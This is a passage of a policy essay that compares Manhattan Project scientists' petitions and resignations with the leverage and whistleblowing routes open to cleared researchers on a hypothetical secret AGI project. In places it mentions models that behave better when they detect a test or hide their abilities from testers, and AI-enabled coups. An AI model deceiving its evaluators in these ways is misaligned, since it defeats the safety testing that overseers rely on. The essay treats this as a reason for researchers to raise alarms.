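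Wigner took the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists wrote their own text asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Gest later counted the signatures in the National Archives and found 67 on the Oak Ridge text and 18 on another petition, dated 13 July. The 67 from Chicago brought his total to about 152. The Army stopped the petition from circulating further at Oak Ridge on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed.

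At Los Alamos the petition went to the physicist Edward Teller. After talking to Oppenheimer, Teller decided not to circulate it, which kept it from the people assembling the bomb. He later said that Oppenheimer had told him scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having agreed with him. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who thought Teller may have agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

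Other staff wrote counter-petitions, and at least one called for using the bomb at once to save American lives. It isn't clear how many people signed them. Nichols told Groves that the collected papers, including the poll, "generally support the present plans for use of the weapon". That was a poor summary, given that about 150 people had asked for conditions, but he was right that the staff were divided.

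#### What happened to it

Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, three days after the first nuclear test. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in a secret file.

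Nichols had recommended sending the papers on to Truman because he thought it would help to "control the individual activities" of the scientists and confine them to proper channels. An official route could therefore be useful to managers even if a protest sent through it had no effect, because people waiting for an answer are less likely to take their protest elsewhere.

Captain Gordon Arneson wrote in a May 1946 memo that the petition was not forwarded to the White House because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the four advisers, and Truman was abroad. Gest found no evidence that Truman ever saw the petition. Szilard had sealed a copy in an envelope, with a request that only someone authorised to open the President's mail should open it. Gest found the envelope torn open, with no official receipt mark.

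Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer told Szilard that he didn't know the reason, but guessed that the petition might lead readers to conclude that dissension had slowed the project. The government declassified the petition in the late 1950s.

It is less clear whether the signatories suffered for signing. Dannen found two Army lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they had left the project. He infers that officials used these lists for retaliation, which is plausible but unproven. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signatories could continue in weapons work after the war and that many couldn't get a clearance. It gives no figures, and it adds that others stayed away for moral reasons.

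### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat, a Pole who came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he explains that he joined because he thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of a post-war arms race. Late that year he concluded that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and he asked to leave.

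Rotblat had better information than most of his colleagues. He recalled in his interview with Sherwin that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 about intelligence that Germany wasn't working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin because direct evidence came later, but Rotblat was sure of it.

Rotblat needed the approval of the intelligence officers at Los Alamos to leave. They had followed him for months and compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that some of the dates were impossible, and the chief of intelligence admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was worried about her, but that wasn't why he left.

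On the way home he lost a box of his research notes and letters, and nobody ever found it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that he couldn't re-enter the United States until 1964 because of the spying accusation.

Resignations often matter because of what the people who stay learn from them. Groves's officers let Rotblat leave, but in a way that would have taught nothing to a colleague who shared his doubts. Claims about his motives need some caution, because Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, says that the familiar story is more complicated than it seems and became public only with Rotblat's essay, four decades later.

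#### Why so few followed him

Many scientists had joined out of fear of Germany, but its surrender in May 1945 didn't lead to a wave of resignations. Rotblat gives several reasons, the most common being curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some scientists thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

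The pace of the work also left little time for doubts. The physicist Richard Feynman, also at Los Alamos, said near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined. But the project's leaders had considered what Germany's defeat would mean for the work. Byers quotes a March 1945 record by Groves, in which he and the Under Secretary of War agreed that the project would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat, even though the race would be over.

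According to IEER's *Always the Target*, officials had discussed and apparently rejected Germany as the first target by May 1943. David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the laboratory's historian, said the scientists had no idea about this.

### Why the wartime protests failed

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why dissent failed. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and knew far more than any petitioner. He disagreed with its advice to attack without warning. Gest cites an account by Alice Kimball Smith in which Bard resigned and then told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary. Truman said he had given the matter careful attention, and the plans went ahead. If Bard couldn't change the decision with the facts and a meeting with the President, it is hard to believe that delivering Szilard's petition a week earlier would have changed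 it.

The contrast between Los Alamos and Chicago is also evidence against secrecy as the main cause. Scientists at Los Alamos could talk more freely about the work, yet organised dissent was much stronger in Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the Met Lab's scientists had more time and distance to reconsider because their main work was over. Oppenheimer's influence probably mattered too.

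Belief in the cause explains more of why dissent was limited. Few people in the Chicago poll opposed all military use, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos kept working. In a Gallup poll two weeks after the bombings, 85% of Americans approved of them. Japan had just surrendered, so the poll doesn't show how people would have answered in June, but it makes a large public revolt seem unlikely.

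The scientists' deference mattered mostly at particular moments, such as when Szilard agreed to use official channels, when Teller took Oppenheimer's advice, and when the Franck committee disclaimed authority over policy. If they had been more defiant, they might have reached more people, but they would probably have risked prosecution.

The lack of time was a more serious problem. The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation, and the final petition came 20 days before Hiroshima. By then the dissenters had also lost most of their bargaining power. The Chicago scientists had largely solved the Met Lab's main problems, so Groves could have managed without them. They didn't threaten to stop work, and such a threat would have been weak. Los Alamos scientists could have caused a serious delay, but they were the busiest and the least organised.

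Belief in the cause and bad timing therefore seem to explain most of what happened in July 1945. Secrecy may have done more damage earlier, by contributing to the bad timing. If the scientists who feared Germany had learned in 1943 that Japan was the likely target, they would have had two years to object, at a time when the Army badly needed them. Many would surely have stayed, but the Army would have found it harder to cope with a few dozen departures from Los Alamos in 1943 than with 150 signatures in the last month.

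### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill on atomic energy. It would have given control to a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed military officers to hold these posts, and set heavy penalties for breaking security rules. May's committee held one day of hearings and expected to move quickly.

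Scientists at the project's main sites objected that the bill would extend military control and wartime secrecy into peacetime research. They lobbied members of Congress and talked to newspapers. The committee reopened its hearings for a day, and Szilard testified. Local groups of scientists formed a federation, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They did this even though Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had endorsed the bill, so they were considerably less deferential than they had been that summer.

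Truman withdrew his support for the Army's bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the programme under five full-time civilian commissioners. Some senators and officials also wanted civilian control, but without the scientists' campaign the Army's bill might well have passed before anyone organised against it.

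The scientists won less on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Restricted Data category, required FBI investigations of people with access to it, and allowed the death penalty for some atomic spying. Congress also set up a military committee to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on military matters. The international control that Franck and Szilard had wanted most never came about, and the United States continued to build bombs.

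#### What had changed since July

The biggest change was that the scientists had an audience. Newspapers and members of Congress wanted to hear from them, and the public knew about the bomb. Eberhart (2020), a republished article on opinion surveys from 1946, reports that only about 2% of Americans hadn't heard of it by August 1946. The Army had published an official account of the project's general science soon after Hiroshima, so scientists could explain the issues without revealing anything new.

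The scientists were still bound to secrecy after Japan surrendered. The Manhattan District, the Army office in charge of the project, wrote to Szilard that the surrender did not change the limits on releasing information. But debating who should run atomic energy required few secret details, whereas a protest in July 1945 would have revealed that the bomb existed.

The scientists could also speak without seeming to put soldiers' lives at risk, and many had university jobs to return to. Congress hadn't made up its mind, and a bill has to go through public stages at which people can object. The scientists' request was easier to accept too, because someone who approved of Hiroshima could still want civilians to run the programme.

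### How a later project would differ

A government would struggle to hide an AGI project as completely as Groves hid the Manhattan Project. The public already knows about frontier AI, and people would notice if well-known researchers disappeared into a government programme. Cleared staff could therefore join public arguments about the law from the start, whereas the atomic scientists could do so only after Hiroshima. But cleared staff would still have trouble warning people about a particular model whose abilities were secret.

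The 1945 decision was also unusual because it concerned a finished weapon during a world war. An AGI project would face many decisions about what to train and whether to release it, so a warning that came too late for one model might still affect the next. Staff needed for the next model would also have more bargaining power than Met Lab scientists had in the summer of 1945.

The Manhattan Project alone can't show how much secrecy reduces dissent, because there was no open American bomb programme to compare it with. The wartime emergency, the fear of Germany and the Army's control also affected the same people at the same time. The records show that managers can delay a protest until after the decision it concerns without punishing anyone. A petition to an AGI project's leaders would risk the same delay if every copy had to pass through the people it criticised and nobody had to report when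 it arrived.

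## Could cleared researchers still hold leverage, and for how long?

In July 1945 the Chicago petitioners knew what they were objecting to, but the Army could manage without them. Cleared researchers on an AGI project might know a lot and also be hard to do without, at least for a while. The best argument that a clearance would preserve or even increase their leverage is as follows.

1. The government will use frontier AI for secret work whether or not the researchers who build it have clearances.
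2. Researchers without clearances can't see what happens in that work.
3. The government can't quickly replace researchers who have clearances.
4. So cleared researchers would know more than uncleared ones, and managers would find it harder to work around their refusal.

The first premise was hard to dispute by 2026. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements covering eight companies for the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The conclusion depends on whether cleared staff could act on what they saw and how long they would stay scarce.

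### What Google's employees couldn't see

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified Pentagon work. Many of them worked at Google DeepMind (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*), and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents (Financial Express, *‘We call on you, Sundar’*).

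The signatories were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they wanted Google to refuse all classified work, not just those uses, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports their claim that Google couldn't monitor how the military deployed its models. If a company forbids a use it can't observe, neither its managers nor its staff will know when a customer breaks the rule.

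According to the letter's organisers, Google had tried a narrower approach, proposing contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reports that employees thought Google's terms were technically unenforceable, since Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. One organiser asked Google to reject classified work "entirely for now", which left room for a later deal if somebody found a way to check what the military was doing.

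Google signed a classified agreement within hours of the letter becoming public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Such contracts take longer than that to negotiate, so managers had probably all but decided before the letter arrived. The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

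Even a chief executive may not know how the military uses a model. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it can't see what they do, has no technical ability to control them and has no "kill switch". That claim helped Anthropic's case, because a company that can't control a deployed model can hardly sabotage it. But the claim is consistent with Amodei's answer, and it suggests that the employees at Google were right about how little they would see.

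### What OpenAI's cleared staff might see, stop or report

OpenAI had already tried a different solution, putting some of its own people inside the classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the deal it reached with the Pentagon in February. Cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government use the models, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", the layers of software that enforce its limits, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable.

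On paper, OpenAI's cleared staff have much better access than the Google signatories expected to have. How much better depends on what "in the loop" means, which OpenAI doesn't define.

#### Seeing

A researcher in the loop might read a sample of live requests, or see only a monthly count of those the classifiers blocked. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which seems to require something closer to reading the requests.

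Even researchers with full access to the requests might not be able to tell how a model is being used. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 500 phone records. An OpenAI researcher who sees the request may not know whose phones they are or what the summary is for, and so may be unable to tell foreign intelligence from domestic surveillance. Need-to-know rules could prevent the researcher from asking.

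Some engineers might learn more from colleagues by working in military settings every day. Biddle obtained a contract amendment dated 27 February that lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it.

The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That is weak evidence that their staff have less access, because the government hadn't yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

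#### Stopping

Since OpenAI controls the safety stack, its staff can presumably block a type of request. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the contract was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. That gives a researcher a fixed text to cite, although the Pentagon's lawyers might interpret it differently.

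Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that the Pentagon was willing to hear OpenAI's technical advice but not its opinion on whether a military action was wise. A cleared researcher could therefore warn that a model misidentifies trucks at night, but would be overstepping by saying that a particular strike was wrong.

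A rule like that would give dissenters on an AGI project more room to object. "This model behaves better when it detects a test" is technical advice, and also one of the best reasons a researcher could have for wanting to stop a training run. Managers couldn't dismiss it as a political opinion, though they could disagree about how much it mattered.

OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon violated it. But the company would make that decision, so a researcher who discovered a violation would have to persuade managers, some of whom might not have the clearance to hear the evidence. The managers would also remember that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. Since June, a presidential memorandum has required agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading AI that the military depends on, so even making a classifier stricter could start a dispute.

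Some critics of military AI don't want the companies to have this power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that decisions about targets and about limits on military force are ultimately the state's obligation. She has a point, because OpenAI's safety team is unelected. But researchers can refuse to take part in a project without claiming the right to decide for everyone else.

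#### Reporting

OpenAI's published account doesn't explain what a cleared employee should do after seeing a violation. It mentions a Pentagon working group on AI capabilities, privacy and national security, but the members would be leaders of the labs and cloud companies and Pentagon officials. A researcher could presumably report the violation to a manager with the right clearance, but couldn't share the details with most of the colleagues whose support would make a refusal effective.

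The clearance gives a few people the facts but stops them from sharing those facts with the people they would need to organise. A cleared researcher at OpenAI might know what had happened but be unable to put it in an open letter like the one the 600 Google employees signed, in which they could object only to what might happen. Uncleared staff could still learn something from their colleagues' behaviour, since they would probably notice if three safety researchers asked to leave a classified programme in the same month.

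At least one person proposed something stronger. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who writes as turntrout, drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight mechanisms for Google, including a review body that Jeff Dean might lead. Turner says Dean didn't champion it. A review body with cleared members and the authority to suspend a use would have given people who knew the facts some power to act on them. Without that authority, its members would have had little more power than people who were only "in the loop".

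### How many refusals would stop the work?

Access is only half of the case for clearances. The other half is scarcity, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters.

Suppose a project has *N* staff and *R* qualified replacements who could start immediately, and it needs *k* people to keep going. If *r* staff refuse to work, the project has *N* − *r* left, plus the *R* replacements. The work stops when that total falls below *k*, which happens when

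*r* > *N* + *R* − *k*.

If a team of 300 needs 200 people and 150 replacements are available, more than 250 people have to refuse before the work stops. If the project requires clearances and only 20 of those replacements have one, more than 120 refusals would be enough. The clearance requirement cuts the number of people who need to act together by more than half, even if the staff are no braver or better organised.

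| Situation | Staff (*N*) | Replacements (*R*) | People needed (*k*) | Fewest refusals that stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance needed | 300 | 150 | 200 | 251 (84%) |
| Clearance needed | 300 | 20 | 200 | 121 (40%) |
| Clearance needed, three teams merged, same workload | 900 | 20 | 200 | 721 (80%) |
| Clearance needed, most work automated | 300 | 20 | 30 | 291 (97%) |

The figures are invented, and a real project would slow down rather than stop when it lost its 121st researcher, because managers would drop the least important work first. Still, the inequality makes it easier to see what would strengthen or weaken the staff's leverage.

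#### The advantage would shrink

If the project sponsored the other 130 candidates on the first day of a dispute, and their clearances took 75 days, the current target for Top Secret, *R* would then return to 150 and the threshold to 250. New people would need some time to learn the work, but a refusal that hadn't succeeded within a few months would probably fail.

A government that expected trouble could clear more people than it needed before a dispute began, or grant some of them temporary access. The scarcity of cleared researchers would therefore give staff the most leverage at the start of a project, when few outsiders had clearances, and less each year as more outsiders got them.

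Merging the labs could also undo staff's leverage. If three teams of 300 joined one project and the work still needed only 200 people, 700 would be spare. More than 720 would then have to refuse, because the project could replace people from its own spare staff. If the merged project took on three times as much work and needed 600 people, the threshold would be 320 out of 900, or a little over a third. Whether a merger weakened staff would therefore depend on whether the government used it to do more research or to avoid duplication.

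#### People who are much harder to replace

The inequality treats researchers as interchangeable, which they aren't. Suppose only eight people know how to recover a very large training run after a hardware failure, and the project needs five of them and has no replacements. For this group, the threshold is 8 + 0 − 5 = 3, so four people could stop the run even if the 292 researchers outside the group kept working. Compartmentalization might create more groups like this by preventing people from learning each other's jobs.

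In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says that when he tried to influence Google in 2026, he doubted that an ethical speech would move Pichai, but thought that "a few hard-to-replace people" who were ready to leave might. He then realised that he might need only Dean, Google's 30th employee, who helps lead the work on Gemini, its main AI model. Turner thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for the company.

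More than 250 DeepMind employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to fight. Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doesn't think Dean used his leverage inside Google, and believes he could have stopped the Pentagon deal. That is one colleague's opinion, and Dean made no public threat that would have tested it. People often become irreplaceable by staying at a company for decades and rising with it, and those people may be the least inclined to threaten to leave.

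Staff can also refuse some work without resigning. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign by Google DeepMind employees and the Communication Workers Union that includes "research strikes", in which researchers would stop working on core products such as Gemini. A strike makes better use of the researchers' scarcity than a petition does, because the company loses their labour while they stay on the payroll and can offer to resume the work. A cleared researcher who did this would face the legal and professional risks described earlier, which are larger for federal employees.

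#### Replacing the whole lab

A customer can also replace a lab instead of its staff, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to other suppliers. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer.

Scarcity therefore gives little protection to staff who object to how the military uses a finished model. If they persuaded their company to withdraw it, the Pentagon would have a few difficult months and then switch to a competitor's. Staff building a model that nobody else has yet have the most leverage. A cleared AGI project would want those people, which is probably the strongest point for the optimistic case.

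### Who would still be there to refuse?

A clearance requirement would also change who was on the team. Suppose 135 of the 300 researchers would refuse to work on a certain training run. Without a clearance requirement, it would take 251 refusals to stop the run, so they would fall far short. With the requirement and only 20 replacements available, 121 refusals would be enough, and they would succeed with 14 people to spare. But if people willing to do the work had been hired instead of just 15 of the 135, only 120 would refuse and the run would go ahead.

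Those 15 could be excluded for reasons other than their opinions, such as foreign citizenship. The Communication Workers Union is British, so many of the DeepMind staff in its campaign presumably couldn't get an American clearance. The best-organised group of AI researchers could therefore lose much of its influence over the most important work before any dispute began.

Others would exclude themselves, since someone who dislikes military secrecy is unlikely to volunteer for years of it. Some objectors have already left. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes an October BBC report in which several current or former DeepMind workers spoke about the company's military work, and EconoTimes adds that some staff were preparing to leave. A handful of resignations hardly affects a lab's output, but Hirschman's worry about exit applies because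 each person who leaves in protest is one fewer who might refuse later.

Selection can still admit people who later object, though. The Army let about 150 future petitioners into the Manhattan Project, including Szilard, whom Groves never trusted. Investigators look for foreign ties, debts and dishonesty, and someone with none of these can still think a training run is reckless. People who join out of patriotism might object more strongly than others if they came to believe the project endangered their country. Officials would also find it harder to call them disloyal after spending months vetting and clearing them.

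Vetting also works best against objections that people already have when they apply. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons can see the problem in advance and stay away, but a researcher who joins willingly and then finds that a model is deceiving its testers has a new objection that no interview could have detected. Selection would therefore probably do more to prevent protests about military use than about losing control of AI.

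Nobody has compared how willing cleared and uncleared AI researchers are to refuse work, so there is no good evidence on how large the effect would be. The projects with the most cleared staff would also be the least likely to allow such a survey. But in the example, a small change in the team cancels a large gain from scarcity, so it would be unwise to assume that a clearance increases researchers' leverage on balance.

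### What happens when the work needs fewer people

AI could weaken staff leverage by reducing *k*, the number of people the project needs, even if no more replacements were cleared. If automation cut *k* from 200 to 30, the threshold would rise from 120 to 290, so 291 of the 300 staff, or 97%, would have to refuse. The same share of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, but they were supporting their chief executive and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. A secret project's staff would be opposing their managers and would have no such offer.

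Once *k* fell to 20, even a unanimous refusal would fail, because the 20 cleared replacements could do everything that still required a person.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supports his case against private superintelligence with a footnote about automated lab employees: a chief executive could stage a coup without the help of human staff. The director of the government project he recommends wouldn't need the staff's cooperation either if its researchers were automated.

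#### Why people's cooperation has mattered

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* applies this reasoning to political power in general. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, the paper notes, but a leader with sufficiently advanced and loyal AI would no longer need human supporters.

Sharp wanted people to notice how much rulers depend on them. Forethought asks what happens when that dependence ends, which is nearly the reverse of Sharp's theory of power. AI researchers could lose their leverage in two ways. AI might replace them in the lab, and it might also replace the soldiers and officials who could otherwise refuse to misuse what the lab had built.

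Forethought's argument depends on AI that can replace people in difficult and varied jobs and that obeys reliably. A leader who couldn't tell whether the systems were loyal would take a large risk by dismissing the humans. Robots would also have to do the physical work, or people would keep some power to obstruct it. The argument could still hold for advanced AI, but these conditions mean that people could keep some leverage for years after AI became better than them at research.

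Another possible obstacle is that developers can train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would preserve something like the check that soldiers provide today, and thousands of copies could refuse at once. Researchers who had leverage in the early years might use it to insist on such training, and the systems could keep refusing after the project no longer needed those researchers.

But customers may not want a product that refuses requests. The Intercept obtained Pentagon contract papers that describe "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon denies that any active contract contains the phrase.

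A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept to disregard that answer, and later said the document wasn't the final version. In the classified deployment contract from 27 February, the government redacted the text under the same heading. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Either way, the papers show that someone at the Pentagon was willing to ask in writing for fewer refusals.

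There are innocent reasons to want a model that refuses less often. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a military doctor should be able to get an answer about treating blast injuries. But training a model to refuse less often could also remove useful refusals, and the cleared researchers who tested it would be best placed to notice.

### How much research had AI taken over by late 2026?

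The case for staff leverage would be out of date if AI had already replaced most researchers. The companies' own figures suggest rapid change, but they don't show that AI development can continue without researchers.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, though people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level is uncertain, but the increase is harder to dismiss unless the ratings also became more lenient.

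Suppose, crudely, that the change cut the number of people a project needed by 26%. In the imaginary team, *k* would fall from 200 to 148 and the threshold would rise from 120 to 172, or from two-fifths of the staff to nearly three-fifths. This estimate probably exaggerates the effect so far, because supervising an AI takes time and a lab that saves labour on one experiment usually runs another.

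OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Many of those tasks would presumably have failed if those people had been on strike.

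Outside tests give more reason for doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often this happens, and newer models may do better. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat, though its models were improving quickly on other measures.

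Together, these findings suggest that AI was taking over much of the coding and running of experiments, while people still chose the questions, rescued failing tasks and judged the answers. A strike by engineers alone would therefore do less damage than two years earlier, but a strike by the people who can tell real results from plausible mistakes might do more, because automated research gives them more results to check.

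Automation could concentrate leverage in a few researchers before removing it. If a project needed 10 people to judge the work of its automated researchers and had only 12 who could do it, three refusals would cause serious trouble. A group that small could easily agree on a demand. But managers could also easily vet its members, pay them extremely well and watch them closely, so a few indispensable researchers might be less likely to refuse than a few hundred ordinary ones.

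How long cleared staff would have strong leverage depends on when the project began and how quickly AI research was automated. Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2027 or 2028 and rapidly self-improving AI by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If those dates are about right, the project might badly need its staff for a year or two, or perhaps only a few months.

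Companies often miss their targets, and judging research may prove much harder to automate than writing code. In that case, cleared specialists could remain important well into the 2030s. But the government would also have had years to clear more replacements, so slow automation alone wouldn't preserve the advantage that staff had at the start.

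## How could staff raise an alarm inside a classified project?

Suppose a cleared researcher finds that a model behaves better when it detects a test. Managers have seen the evidence and plan to start the next training run anyway. Under US law, the researcher can report this to several people, but only those already in charge of the run could stop it quickly.

### Who may hear the report, and who can block it

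How staff can raise an alarm depends on which agency runs the project. For an intelligence agency, the main law is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It lets employees of the agency and its contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress, including the classified details.

1. The researcher tells a manager who has the right clearance and a need to know. The act doesn't require this step, but most people would start there.
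2. The researcher complains to the inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing in an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible.
3. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the researcher may go to the committees directly. They must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions for doing so securely.

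In the earlier example, the next training run was 15 working days away, which is 21 calendar days. Steps 2 and 3 can also take 21 calendar days, so the committees could receive the complaint on the day the run started, even if every official met their deadline.

The inspector general can block the report by finding it not credible, and the agency head can delay it by holding on to it or being slow to give instructions. The researcher can't challenge either of them in court. Once the committees have the report, they can question officials and threaten the project's budget, but they can't order a pause.

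#### If the project isn't an intelligence activity

An urgent concern has to relate to an intelligence activity, and training a general-purpose AI isn't obviously one. If the Energy Department or a research arm of the Pentagon ran the project, the 1998 act might not apply at all.

A contractor's employee would rely on two laws against retaliation, one covering the Pentagon and NASA and the other covering most civilian agencies. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that these laws protect disclosures to members of Congress and representatives of its committees. The employee can also go to an inspector general. Neither law sets a deadline for getting a safety warning to Congress.

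They also don't permit anyone to share classified information with a person who isn't authorised to receive it. The researcher would have to find a member or staffer who could lawfully hear the details. That could be difficult if the project were a "waived" special access program, the most restricted kind, because the Pentagon has to brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each relevant committee.

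If one of those members questioned the contractor, the contractor would have to tell the White House under Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November 2026. It would also have to obey instructions to withhold material that the White House or an agency considers privileged. The order doesn't change the whistleblower laws, and National Law Review advises that employers generally can't require employees to seek approval before making a protected disclosure.

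The company itself has less protection. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, thinks the order is unconstitutional, but she points out that whistleblower law doesn't stop the government from cancelling a company's contracts because it cooperated with Congress. A researcher could lawfully alert a committee, and their employer could still refuse to give the committee the test results.

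### Does a disputed safety judgement qualify?

A researcher's warning about a model would probably count as an "urgent concern" if it were worded carefully. An urgent concern can be a "serious or flagrant problem" or a "deficiency", so nobody has to have broken a law, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. "This model hides what it can do from its testers" is a factual claim. If the researcher adds "We should wait three months", which is much closer to a policy opinion, an inspector general who wanted to avoid a fight could treat the whole complaint as a policy disagreement.

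A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity also counts as an urgent concern. If the project's leaders had told the committees that the model passed its tests, the researcher could report that the statement was false without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

The laws against retaliation use a different test, protecting someone who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In cases brought by federal employees under similar wording, courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A deceptive AI could do extremely serious harm, but the researcher and the managers disagree about how likely that is and how soon it might happen.

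If three of ten testers think a model is deceiving them, their belief could be reasonable even if they are in the minority, since the law doesn't require whistleblowers to be right. Managers would reply that seven equally qualified people disagree. No court seems to have decided a case like this about AI, so a careful lawyer would probably tell the three that they had a decent argument but could still lose.

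A written safety rule would make the researcher's position much stronger. If a regulation or the project's contract barred any run until an unexplained test result had been resolved, the researcher could report a violation without having to win an argument about probabilities. Whoever writes the project's rules therefore has a lot of influence over which warnings the law protects.

### What happens to the person who reports

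The 1998 act created a route to Congress but didn't ban retaliation. Congress banned retaliation against intelligence employees in 2014 and extended the ban to contractors' employees in 2018. The law leaves enforcement of the ban to the president, so a researcher dismissed from an intelligence project can't sue under it.

A separate law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. The holder has 90 days to appeal within the agency. The agency must show that it would have made the same decision without the report, but reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the security threat. A panel of three inspectors general can then review the case and recommend restoring the clearance, but the agency head decides. The law bars court review, much as *Egan* does for clearance decisions generally.

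Contractors' employees outside intelligence work have better legal options if they lose their job but keep their clearance. According to National Law Review, they generally have three years to complain to an inspector general and can later take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. They can win reinstatement and back pay.

#### The contractor bill

That protection has a gap, because an official can sometimes lawfully tell a company to punish someone if the instruction is mandatory and within the official's authority. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), which the U.S. Senate passed on 21 May, would close the gap by denying officials any authority to request a reprisal. The text reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026) would also protect a contractor's employee who refuses an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation related to the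 contract.

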